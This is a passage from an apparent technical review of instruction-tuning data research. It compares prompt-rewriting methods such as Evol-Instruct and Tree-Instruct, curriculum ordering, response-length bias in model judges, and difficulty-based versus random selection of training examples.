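Evol-Instruct increases diversity partly by design, since about one operation in six produces a new prompt on another subject. The other operations can also move a prompt away from the original request. *Tag-Evol* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the expansion of (x − 2)(x + 2)(x² + 4). After three rounds of Evol-Instruct, the prompt also asked how the result illustrates an algebraic identity and how it helps to solve quartic equations. The new prompt covers more topics and calls for a longer response, but the product to expand is the same, so the algebra in the original request is no harder.

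Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o tag 50 prompts before and after rewriting, using the InsTag method. Three rounds of Evol-Instruct raised the average number of tags per prompt from 2.12 to 2.44, or 15%. The number of different tags across the 50 prompts rose from 45 to 62, or 38%. By this measure, Evol-Instruct increased the diversity of the set more than the complexity of each prompt. The sample is small, but the result shows why a gain from Evol-Instruct cannot be assumed to come from complexity alone.

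Zhao and colleagues designed Tree-Instruct to limit this drift. They reasoned that a language model told to complicate a sentence tends to continue it with something new, whereas a model told to add nodes to a tree has to insert detail into the existing request. GPT-4 rated the rewrites' consistency with the originals from 0 to 1, giving Tree-Instruct 0.69 and Evol-Instruct's deepening operation 0.56, so Tree-Instruct reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

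### Tree-Instruct

Tree-Instruct uses a single request to GPT-4 to parse the prompt into a tree, add nodes, and turn the tree back into text. Zhao and colleagues restrict the new nodes to nouns and verbs because they think adjectives and prepositions add little complexity. They also tell GPT-4 to return only the finished prompt, without the trees, so "ten nodes" is the number they asked for, and GPT-4 may have added more or fewer.

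They drew 1,000 random examples from a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, made three rewritten sets by adding 3, 6 or 10 nodes to every prompt, and had GPT-4 respond to the new prompts. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on each set for ten epochs and measured its AlpacaEval win rate against text-davinci-003. For comparison, they also trained it on the same 1,000 prompts after three rounds of deepening, and on 4,000 original examples.

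| Training set | Examples | Tokens | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 1,000 | 186,464 | 46.02 | 4.74 |
| 3 nodes added | 1,000 | 385,760 | 59.53 | 6.10 |
| 6 nodes added | 1,000 | 546,731 | 66.38 | 6.27 |
| 10 nodes added | 1,000 | 608,556 | 72.66 | 6.43 |
| Evol-Instruct deepening | 1,000 | 556,981 | 64.20 | not given |
| Original prompts | 4,000 | 757,042 | 55.85 | not given |

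The win rate rises with every increase in complexity, both overall and in each of the five groups of prompts that make up AlpacaEval. But the gain per node shrinks, from 4.5 points for each of the first three nodes to 2.3 for each of the next three and 1.6 for each of the last four. Zhao and colleagues call the pattern a scaling law, but it is based on four data points, and they leave open whether the improvement eventually stops.

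Deepening did almost as well as adding six nodes, with a similar number of tokens. The gap of about two points on 805 test prompts is close to what chance could produce, so keeping the rewrites on topic may not have mattered much.

The gain was far smaller on better data. OpenChat is a set of 6,206 conversations between people and GPT-4, filtered from about 90,000 on ShareGPT. Zhao and colleagues added three nodes to prompts in 1,147 of the conversations and replaced the originals with the new versions. LLaMA 2's win rate rose from 84.56% to 86.19%, and the older LLaMA 1's rose from 80.87% to 81.82%. The gain was smaller partly because fewer than a fifth of the conversations changed, and partly because a model that already wins 85% of its contests has less room to improve. A gain of 1.6 points is again within the range of chance.

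### The comparison at equal tokens

The 4,000-example set tests whether the rewritten sets did better only because they contained more text. It had 24% more tokens than the ten-node set, but its win rate was almost 17 points lower. Quadrupling the simple examples did raise the win rate by ten points, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra tokens explain part of the gain and complexity explains the rest.

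The two sets contain similar numbers of tokens, but the training runs differed in how many tokens the model processed. Zhao and colleagues used the same number of training steps for both sets. Over ten epochs, the model saw 10,000 hard examples, counting repeats of the original 1,000. If the batch size was also the same, it saw each of the 4,000 simple examples only two and a half times. It would then have processed about 6.1 million tokens of hard data and 1.9 million of simple data. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates fixed and found that repetition alone can raise scores considerably, so the comparison favors the hard prompts. A fairer version would train on the simple set until the model had processed as many tokens as it did with the hard set.

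### Training from easy to hard

Even if hard prompts are best, a developer might want to start with easy ones, an approach called curriculum learning. Zhao and colleagues tested this with their three rewritten sets. They trained on the 3-node, 6-node and 10-node examples in that order, giving each set a third of the steps, and compared the result with the reverse order and with a random mixture.

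| Order of training | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Mixed | 62.59 |
| Hard to easy | 65.05 |
| Easy to hard | 70.95 |
| Hardest only | 72.66 |

Training from easy to hard worked better than mixing the sets, but training only on the ten-node set worked at least as well. Zhao and colleagues infer that large models no longer need easy examples as a foundation. Repetition could again be part of the explanation, because when three sets share the same number of steps, each example is repeated about a third as often. This would help explain why the mixture scored lower than the six-node set alone (66.38), even though a third of the mixture was the hardest data. The easy-to-hard run also ended on the examples with the longest responses, and these may have had the most influence on how the model wrote afterwards.

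Other experiments don't consistently favor one order. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 mathematics problems and changed only the order. When they sorted the problems by number of reasoning steps, Llama 3.1 8B solved 60.4% of a sample of GSM8K's grade-school problems after training from easy to hard, 70.9% after hard to easy, and 62.5% after shuffling. On the harder MATH problems, easy to hard did best, at 21.9%, compared with 20.3% for hard to easy and 18.6% for shuffling. For Mistral 7B, shuffling beat both orders on MATH. Each test had 512 problems, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the ten-point gap on GSM8K is large and contradicts the usual advice.

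The best order may depend on the task. *mR3* (2025) trained a model to grade other models' responses and found that ordering the data from easy to hard worked best of six schedules. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), which is about generating neural network designs, a random order of training stages matched or beat the planned order's best score at most stages. But the random order was less stable, and after one epoch the model failed on all fifteen attempts. Order may therefore affect the reliability of a training run more than the quality of its best model.

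### Response length and the GPT-4 judge

In Tree-Instruct's example about air pollution, adding ten nodes lengthened the prompt from 10 words to 44, while the average training example, counting prompt and response together, grew by 421 tokens. If that prompt is typical, most of the added text is in GPT-4's responses. AlpacaEval's bias toward longer responses could therefore account for some of the gain. Zhao and colleagues used the uncorrected win rate, and Dubois and colleagues published the length-controlled version only after that experiment.

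Zhu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) provide the missing comparison in *TAG-INSTRUCT* by rerunning both rewriting methods on 5,000 Alpaca prompts. The base model was Llama 3 8B, the teacher was Ministral, a model of about the same size, and the judge was GPT-4o mini.

| Training set | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 5,000 prompts | 5.09 | 9.33 | 3.1 |
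| Evol-Instruct | 9.90 | 12.29 | 16.8 |
| Tree-Instruct | 10.47 | 10.89 | 16.6 |

Tree-Instruct more than doubled the raw win rate on AlpacaEval, a gain of 5.4 points, but the length-controlled gain was only 1.6. With a smaller base model, Llama 3.2 3B, the raw gain was 3.8 points and the length-controlled gain was 1.5. Much of Tree-Instruct's advantage on AlpacaEval therefore seems to come from longer responses. Controlling for length reduced Evol-Instruct's gain less, from 4.8 points to 3.0.

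Both methods also did far better on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries from real users. This could mean that training on complex prompts helps most with complex requests. But Arena-Hard also relies on a model as judge, and Zhu and colleagues do not report length-controlled scores for it.

The length correction needs examples of a model writing both longer and shorter responses than the baseline, but *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. If a model's responses are nearly all long, as they may be after training on rewritten prompts, the correction is an extrapolation. It can also remove too much, because the extra text in a longer response sometimes makes it better.

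Response length cannot explain every gain. On the OpenChat data, Tree-Instruct brought small improvements even though responses on the test were 3% to 5% shorter. Zhu and colleagues also compared two versions of their rewriting method whose training responses averaged almost the same length (1,007 and 1,037 tokens). The length-controlled win rates were 15.4% and 19.5%, so the content of the examples mattered as well.

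### The teacher's contribution

Using a stronger teacher model can improve results much more than rewriting prompts. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Ministral with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher, Tree-Instruct's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.9% to 32.7%, and Evol-Instruct's rose from 12.3% to 36.3%. Adding nodes with Ministral had raised the win rate by less than two points.

The teacher wrote both the new prompts and the responses, so this result does not show which of them improved the model. Wang and colleagues separated the two roles by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write all the responses and varying only the model that rewrote the prompts. When the prompts were rewritten with Evol-Instruct, the fine-tuned model scored 68.3% on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter rewriter and 66.1% with the 72-billion-parameter one. The smaller model apparently rewrote the prompts just as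 well, which suggests that a strong teacher helps mainly through its responses. This evidence comes from grade-school mathematics, though, and open-ended requests might need a better rewriter.

When the original and rewritten sets have responses from different models, part of the gain may come from the change of teacher model rather than from the harder prompts. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 throughout, but the original prompts kept the responses already in the dataset while the rewritten prompts got new ones, possibly from a different version of GPT-4 or with different settings.

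### Scoring by running code

Programming tests don't need a judge, because a program either passes or fails. *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted Evol-Instruct to code. GPT-3.5 made each task harder by adding requirements or reasoning steps, replacing a common requirement with a rarer one, including faulty code to mislead, or demanding better use of time and memory. It also wrote the responses.

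Luo and colleagues then trained the 15-billion-parameter model StarCoder separately on the original tasks and on each round of rewrites, with about the same number of examples each time. These are the shares of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, that each model solved:

| Training data | Examples | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 20,000 | 45.7 |
| Round 1 | 18,800 | 56.1 |
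| Round 2 | 19,700 | 53.0 |
| Round 3 | 19,300 | 54.3 |
| Round 4 | 19,000 | 51.2 |

The first round of rewriting raised the score by ten points when the training sets had equal numbers of examples. The score still rose by seven points, from 44.5% to 51.8%, when each set had 2.3 million tokens instead. A preference for long responses cannot explain this result, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that rewriting had made the training tasks more similar to the test problems. This is some of the best evidence that rewriting teaches models something useful.

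This is weaker evidence that difficulty is the cause. If harder tasks teach more, the second, third and fourth rounds should have beaten the first, and none of them did. The differences among the four rounds are small for a test of this size, but they show no upward trend. The first round also introduced GPT-3.5's new responses, so if the original tasks kept responses from an older model, some of the jump reflects better responses. Alternatively, difficulty may help only up to a point that one round of rewriting already reaches. Combining all the rounds worked best, which could be due to difficulty, variety or the larger number of examples.

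### A control that would isolate difficulty

The comparison that these experiments lack is a set of easy prompts with responses as long and as careful as those for the hard ones. A researcher could have one teacher respond afresh to both the original and the rewritten prompts, then ask it for more detail on the originals until the average lengths matched. Adding short versions would give four training sets:

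| | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | A | B |
| Rewritten prompts | C | D |

The rewriting experiments have roughly compared A with D. Comparing B with D would show the effect of harder prompts at a given response length, and comparing A with B would show the effect of longer responses. If D did no better than B, the benefit of rewriting would come from the responses.

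Every model should also see each example the same number of times, and the tests should have answers that a program can check. The researcher should measure the base model's success rate on both sets of prompts, because a rewrite can add parts to a prompt without making the task harder. WizardLM used ChatGPT's ratings as evidence that its prompts had become harder, but such ratings can differ greatly from actual difficulty.

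In some subjects, difficulty can be only partly separated from response length. A problem that takes fourteen steps needs a longer solution than one that takes six, and padding the shorter solution with repetition would make it a worse example. The four sets are easy to make for requests for descriptions, plans or advice.

### Results with stronger base models

Newer base models have seen more mathematics, code and dialogue in pretraining, so they may gain less from rewritten prompts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models of similar size on the same data. They took ordinary prompts for general tasks, mathematics and programming, applied three rounds of Evol-Instruct, and used one teacher model to write all the responses. The averages below cover seven scores, six of which are based on checkable answers or constraints.

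| Base model | Original prompts | Evol-Instruct | Tag-Evol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33.9 | 40.0 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6 | 47.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 61.7 |

Evol-Instruct raised the scores of the two weaker models by about six points but did not improve Qwen2.5's, even though the rewritten set had three times as many examples as the original. On GSM8K, for instance, Qwen2.5 solved 87.4% of the problems after training on the originals and 87.1% after training on the rewrites. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 had already learned what the original prompts cover, and that rewriting each prompt separately did not add enough new material.

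The paper's own method, Tag-Evol, did improve Qwen2.5, by 2.7 points, with most of the gain on IFEval and MATH. It collects tags from the whole set of prompts and has a model work several of them into each prompt, so a request to reverse a string might also involve arithmetic and checking a form. But Tag-Evol also raises diversity more than Evol-Instruct does. After the last round, the 50 sampled prompts had 103 different tags with Tag-Evol and 62 with Evol-Instruct, and averaged 3.28 and 2.44 tags per prompt. The improvement may therefore come from new combinations of topics as much as from harder tasks.

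A larger base model can benefit more from harder prompts than a smaller one. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) compared small and large base models for each kind of task. Evol-Instruct's gain on programming fell from 3.7 points for the small model to 1.2 for the large one, but its gain on grade-school mathematics rose from 6.3 to 8.6. The large model started at about 71% on the mathematics test, far below Qwen2.5's 87%, so training on problems of that kind could still improve it.

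Further rewriting has brought smaller gains when the prompts were already hard. *SAND-Math* (2025) describes adding machine-written mathematics problems to LIMO, the small set of difficult problems. LIMO alone gave a score of 71.50. Adding the new problems as first written raised that score by 1.44 points, while adding versions rewritten to be harder raised it by 2.89. *SAND-Math* credits the improvement mainly to difficulty, but by these figures only half of it came from the harder rewrites and the other half from having more problems.

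## Experiments that select examples from a larger pool

A selection experiment varies only which existing examples a model is trained on. The researcher scores every example in a pool for difficulty and fine-tunes a base model on the highest-scoring slice, often 5% or 10%. The result is compared with two other models fine-tuned from the same base, one on the whole pool and one on a random slice of equal size. Each prompt keeps its original response, so selection, unlike rewriting, adds no new text from a teacher model. But the top slice can differ from the rest of the pool in subject, source, response length and error rate as well as in difficulty.

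If a model trained on examples selected by a difficulty score outperforms one trained on the whole pool, that is weak evidence for the score, because a model trained on a random subset often does too. In *The Harder The Better*, Shang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on a random 5% of Alpaca. A judge preferred its responses 73% of the time over those of a model trained on all 52,000 examples. A score should therefore be tested against random selection, preferably using several random subsets, since their results vary. When Xia and colleagues drew five random sets of 10,000 examples from one pool, the resulting models' average scores ranged from 51.6 to 54.0.

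### Early results in favor of hard examples

The best-known favorable results date from 2023 and early 2024. They are now mostly of historical interest because they come from models such as LLaMA 1 and OPT, which are far behind current ones.

Li and colleagues designed the IFD score for this kind of selection. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, tested it on somewhat newer models. They kept the 10% of examples with the highest IFD in each of two datasets, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on them, and had GPT-4.1 mini compare the responses with those of models trained on the full datasets. The IFD models' wins exceeded their losses by 19% to 29% of the test prompts. Results on checkable answers were less consistent. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47.5% to 53.4% with one dataset and fell from 55.4% to 50.6% with the other. These comparisons did not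 include a randomly chosen subset, so the gains may come from using a small set rather than from the score.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who developed Deita, built a stronger pool of 300,000 examples from the training sets of good chatbots and a weaker, more repetitive pool of 100,000. They selected 6,000 examples from each pool using one score at a time, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each selection, and measured its MT-Bench score out of 10.

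| Selection by | Part of the example scored | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Prompt length | prompt | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Number of InsTag tags | prompt | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Deita's complexity score | prompt | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| IFD | both | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Perplexity | response | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Response length | response | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Deita's quality score | both | 6.19 | 5.67 |

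Deita's complexity score is based only on the prompt, so its gains of 0.43 and 0.64 are the most direct support for harder prompts in this group of studies. But these gains are not much larger than the noise. Random selection from the weaker pool scored 4.93 in this comparison and 4.34 in a separate comparison of ways to increase diversity, a difference almost as large as the 0.64 gain. The advantage also disappeared when selection by complexity was limited to a random 50,000 examples from the stronger pool, where it scored only 5.73. On the weaker pool, choosing the longest responses worked as well as choosing the most complex prompts.

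The full Deita recipe combines complexity, quality and diversity. It ranks examples by their complexity score multiplied by their quality score, then selects from the top down, skipping any example too similar to one already selected. Training on 6,000 examples selected from the stronger pool gave an MT-Bench score of 6.46. Mistral 7B scored 7.32 when trained on 10,000 examples selected by the recipe and 5.89 when trained on 10,000 chosen at random. Training on as few as 3,000 selected examples matched training on the full 300,000, and adding more eventually lowered the score. This is good evidence that careful selection can replace a lot of data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the recipe also selects for quality and diversity.

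Mekala and colleagues separated difficulty from diversity more carefully. They grouped similar examples into clusters, then divided each cluster into a hard, a middle and an easy third according to how late a model learned each example. All three sets therefore drew equally on every cluster. Models trained on the hard third beat models trained on everything, while models trained on the easy third did worse than those trained on a random third. For a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model trained on Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people, training on the hard third gave a win rate 10 points higher than training on the middle third and 23 points higher than training on the easy third. In a further test with 10% of the data, models trained on hard examples won 54% to 59% of comparisons with models trained on random examples from the same clusters.

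A small model could also select data for a much larger one. When a 350-million-parameter model selected the hard examples for a 13-billion-parameter model, the larger model's average win rate was only 1.4 points lower than when it selected its own. Larger models also needed fewer hard examples. The 13-billion-parameter OPT model trained on 3% of Alpaca outperformed the same model trained on the full dataset.

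Response length complicates this study's results, because responses in the hardest 1% of Alpaca averaged 547 characters, against 270 for the whole dataset, and the study used a GPT-3.5 judge with no correction for length. The advantage of training on harder examples was smaller in human ratings than in the judge's. Ten students preferred a model trained on the hardest 5% in 58 comparisons and one trained on all of Alpaca in 50, with 42 ties.

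### Selection by cognitive level

*The Harder The Better* is a later attempt to define difficulty without relying on a model's loss. Shang and colleagues reduced Alpaca to 2,600 examples in three steps:

1. A reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, removed the lowest-scoring 80%.
2. A score for "intrinsic hardness" removed half of the rest.
3. A score for "extraneous hardness" removed half again.

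Intrinsic hardness comes partly from Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that ranks thinking skills from remembering (1) through understanding, applying, analyzing and evaluating to creating (6). A language model marks the levels an example involves, and this part of the score is the sum of their numbers. An example that involves only analysis gets 4, while one that involves remembering, understanding and applying gets 6, so several easy skills together can count for more than one advanced skill. The other part of the score rises with the number of academic disciplines an example draws on and the distance between them.

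Extraneous hardness has less to do with the task. It combines the example's total length, the ratio of response to prompt length, and a measure of how clearly the example belongs to its own cluster. The published formula rescales total length to between 0 and 1 but does not rescale the ratio. A 10-word prompt with a 200-word response therefore gets 20 points from the ratio alone, so the last step would mostly keep short prompts with long responses.

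The method had the highest overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro at all three model sizes:

| Training set | 1B model (%) | 3B model (%) | 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 examples | 18.5 | 29.4 | 32.8 |
| Random 2,600 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 37.0 |
| AlpaGasus, 2,600 | 20.7 | 30.7 | 38.2 |
| *The Harder The Better*, 2,600 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 39.1 |

Random selection alone produced two-thirds of the 8B model's improvement over training on the full dataset. Meta had already fine-tuned this model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so training on Alpaca's older responses may have made it worse, and a smaller set may have done less damage. AlpaGasus, which keeps examples that GPT-3.5 rates highly, came within a point. Shang and colleagues did not test the hardness scores without the reward model, so the remaining gain could come from better responses.

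The same study also compared 200 hard examples about traditional Chinese medicine, which a model wrote, with 10,000 simpler ones. Qwen3-8B scored 61.8% on a medical entrance exam after training on the hard set and 58.8% after the simple one. The exam has 165 questions, so the difference is five questions.

### Random choice as a baseline

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested whether selection methods work outside the settings their developers tested. The study applied AlpaGasus, IFD, Deita and selection by response length to four datasets, selecting 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in more than 60 configurations. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, only Deita consistently beat random selection. IFD was the best method on Dolly with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000.

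The ranking of methods also depended on the test. Random selection was the worst method on MMLU but competitive on the average of seven knowledge and reasoning tests. Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval were almost unrelated, and at the largest budget they tended to move in opposite directions. A selection method chosen for its score on one of these two tests could therefore do poorly on the other.

Another result from the same study suggests that the selection methods do find some useful examples. Diddee and Ippolito removed every example that any of the methods had chosen, then drew random sets from what was left. These sets usually performed worse than all the others, including ordinary random ones. But the ordinary random sets evidently contained enough useful examples to do nearly as well as the selected sets, and choosing them cost almost nothing. For Alpaca, renting the computers to score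 every example cost about $111 with IFD and $34 with Deita, while training on the entire dataset cost about $16.

Xia and colleagues suspected that selection methods developed on small datasets from a single source would fail on larger, more varied ones. Their two pools were OpenHermes, which has a million mostly machine-written examples from 16 sources, and 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat. They selected 10,000 examples from each pool to fine-tune Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The figures below are averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

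| Training set | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, range of five draws | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| Highest IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| Highest total loss | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| Longest in each cluster | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

IFD did worse than every random draw in three of the four cases. Selecting by total loss also did worse than every random draw on OpenHermes, but it beat them all on WildChat with Qwen2, so how well a score works can depend on the pool. The study tested six methods against random choice, and none was significantly better.

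Ten thousand examples were not always enough. Training on the whole pool beat the average random draw by 1 to 4 points overall, but the difference in mathematics could be much larger. Llama 3 solved 54% to 60% of GSM8K after training on random examples from OpenHermes and 73% after training on the whole dataset. Qwen2, which already solved 72% before fine-tuning, did slightly better with the random sets than with the full million examples. More data seems to have helped most where the base model lacked the skill.

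### Selecting examples that resemble the target tasks

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger pool of 5.8 million examples from the source datasets of Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model. They also took a random subset of 200,000 as a second pool. From each pool, they selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately for each task.

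| Method | Average, 200,000 pool | Average, 5.8 million pool | AlpacaEval, 5.8 million pool | SQuAD, 5.8 million pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 29.0 | 78.0 |
| Highest IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 2.5 | 74.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 88.5 |

IFD greatly improved the model's AlpacaEval score but hurt its performance on SQuAD, where each answer is a short passage from a given text. IFD would have looked successful if the model had been evaluated only on a chatbot test such as AlpacaEval. Ivison and colleagues attribute the pattern to the selection scores being biased toward certain source datasets.

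Both difficulty scores did worse with the larger pool. A likely reason is that 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the small pool but less than the top 0.2% of the large one. If errors and oddities tend to get the highest scores, a larger pool supplies more of them.

The successful method, RDS+, selects examples by their similarity to sample queries for the target task, regardless of difficulty. It runs a few dozen to a few hundred of these queries and the pool through the base model, and represents each text by a weighted average of the model's internal states. It then takes the pool examples most similar to each query in turn. For GSM8K, this selects more examples with written reasoning. RDS+ has an advantage over random selection because the sample queries contain information about the test.

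To remove that advantage, Ivison and colleagues used queries from other sources and selected one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. Selection using difficult user queries from Arena-Hard averaged 50.4, almost the same as selection using queries from the test tasks (50.9). Ordinary queries from WildChat averaged 47.8, about the same as balanced random choice (47.5). Examples resembling hard requests may be more useful, but the Arena-Hard version did far worse than random choice (67.3 against 74.7) when they repeated it with Llama 3.1 8B and a newer pool.

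### The longest responses

Response length is another baseline that a difficulty score should beat, since it costs almost nothing to compute. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 then compared the model with three others built on the same base:

| Opponent's training set | Longest-response model wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
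|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 46.3 | 25.4 | 28.3 |
| AlpaGasus, 1,000 examples | 67.7 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| All of Alpaca | 72.4 | 12.4 | 15.2 |

The judge's preference for long responses does not easily explain the win over LIMA, because the two models' responses averaged 225 and 212 tokens. It could explain much of the other two wins, since those opponents' responses were less than half as long. The win over LIMA also did not hold when the base model was Llama 2 13B, with which the longest-response model won 36% of its contests against LIMA and lost 44%.

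Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that long responses contain more to learn and are harder to memorize, so the model has to learn the style of a good response. GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest-response examples 3.5 out of 5, below AlpaGasus's cutoff of 4.5, so few of them would have passed its filter.

In Xia and colleagues' experiments, selecting long examples from each cluster helped Llama 3 on both pools, even though none of the tests rewarded length. It did not help Qwen2, whose scores stayed within the range of random selection. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts. These results weaken the case for difficulty scores that favor long responses, because any gain may come from length.

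### Coverage as a rival explanation

Pandia and colleagues proposed a reason why random choice is hard to beat. They tested five difficulty scores (perplexity, confidence, variability, variance of gradients and PVI) on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The data came from Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA, three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and common sense. They chose these sets because fine-tuning on them improves accuracy by roughly ten points or more. For each score, they trained on the hardest 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the questions.

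The best difficulty score varied with the dataset. Variability worked well on Social IQa, and variance of gradients worked well on the other two. Random selection was competitive on all three datasets and often the best. Training on half of the data was usually enough to match training on the full set, so much of the data was redundant.

Pandia and colleagues then measured how well each slice covered its pool. They represented every example by the model's final internal state, grouped the examples into clusters, and recorded the share of examples in each cluster. If P is the set of shares for the whole pool, Q is the same for the slice, and M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

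$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}.$$

The divergence is zero when the slice has the same proportions as the pool. If the pool is split evenly between two clusters, a slice with a 60–40 split has a divergence of about 0.007 (using base-2 logarithms), and a slice entirely from one cluster has a divergence of about 0.31.

Random slices had the lowest divergence from the pool in every setting. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so models trained on slices that resembled the pool more closely tended to be more accurate.

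This correlation is weaker evidence for coverage than it appears, because it combines slices of different sizes. A slice with 75% of the pool necessarily resembles the pool more than a slice with 1% does, but it also has 75 times as many examples, so some of the correlation must come from size. Pandia and colleagues say they have not established that coverage causes the higher accuracy.

A more direct test is to select for coverage and see whether the model improves. Their method groups the pool into as many clusters as there are examples to select, then takes one example at random from each cluster. On the three question sets, it did about as well as random choice, as one would expect if random choice already covers a uniform pool well. Coverage should matter more in a mixed pool, where a small random sample can miss whole kinds of request. They therefore fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on slices of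 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a training mixture that spans many domains. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, on BBH (a set of hard reasoning problems) and on HumanEval, where a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works.

| Method | MMLU, 25% slice | BBH, 25% slice | HumanEval, 5% slice | HumanEval, 25% slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of gradients | 61.2 | 48.3 | 33.6 | 32.3 |
| Variability | 61.9 | 47.9 | 31.5 | 30.6 |
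| Perplexity | 61.7 | 48.3 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| Confidence | 62.1 | 48.0 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| Random | 61.7 | 48.2 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Coverage | 62.6 | 48.4 | 31.8 | 40.2 |
| Full 50,000 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

The methods barely differ on MMLU and BBH at this size. On HumanEval, selecting by difficulty score with a 25% slice does at least 5 points worse than random selection, or about eight of the 164 problems. Selecting for coverage does 2.7 points better than random selection with the same slice, or four or five problems, but 4.7 points worse with a 5% slice. The evidence against these difficulty scores is stronger than the evidence that selecting for coverage beats random selection. No slice came close to the full set on HumanEval, so for writing code, the amount of data mattered more than how it was selected.

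### Hard examples with coverage held fixed

If poor coverage hides a real benefit of difficulty, taking the hardest example from each cluster should beat taking a random one. Pandia and colleagues tested this, using perplexity to measure difficulty, and found no improvement. With small slices, taking the hardest examples sometimes reduced accuracy. D² pruning, an existing method that balances difficulty against diversity, did best in a few cases on Social IQa, but on other datasets it could leave the model less accurate than before fine-tuning.

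Mekala and colleagues found the opposite. Their hard examples beat random ones from the same clusters. Differences between the studies could explain this. Mekala and colleagues used open-ended prompts and a judge that may favor long responses, which would help a score that selects long responses. Pandia and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, whose short answers leave no room for better style. They also made many more clusters, so they chose each hardest example from only a few similar ones.

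On OpenHermes, Xia and colleagues also applied each score within clusters instead of across the whole pool. Selection by total loss improved by 3.2 points for Qwen2 and 4.9 for Llama 3, while selection by IFD improved by 2.4 points for Llama 3 but fell by 0.5 for Qwen2. Restoring coverage recovered some of the points lost by selecting extreme examples, but both methods still averaged below random selection, so the results don't show an advantage for hard examples.

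### Whether hard examples make good demonstrations

Han and Huang looked for a more direct measure of what a model learns from an example. They used the fact that language models can learn from an example placed in the prompt, without being trained on it. For each candidate example, they found related prompts in the dataset and measured how far the IFD of those prompts fell when the candidate was placed before them as a worked example. If a related prompt's IFD drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the candidate's influence on it is 0.1.

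The paper then compares the ranking by influence with the ranking by IFD. Its abstract reports that harder examples have less influence, but its table gives positive rank correlations, 0.39 for one dataset and 0.26 for the other, so harder examples were somewhat more helpful overall. But the relationship disappears among the hardest examples. Only 10% and 14% of the examples in the top tenth by IFD were also in the top tenth by influence, and two unrelated rankings would share about 10%.

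Selecting examples by influence, with a rule against picking similar ones, gave results close to those of IFD. Its winning margin over the full dataset was slightly larger than IFD's in three of four comparisons and slightly smaller in the fourth. Because the two methods selected mostly different examples, their similar results suggest that neither set was uniquely valuable.

### What high scores pick out

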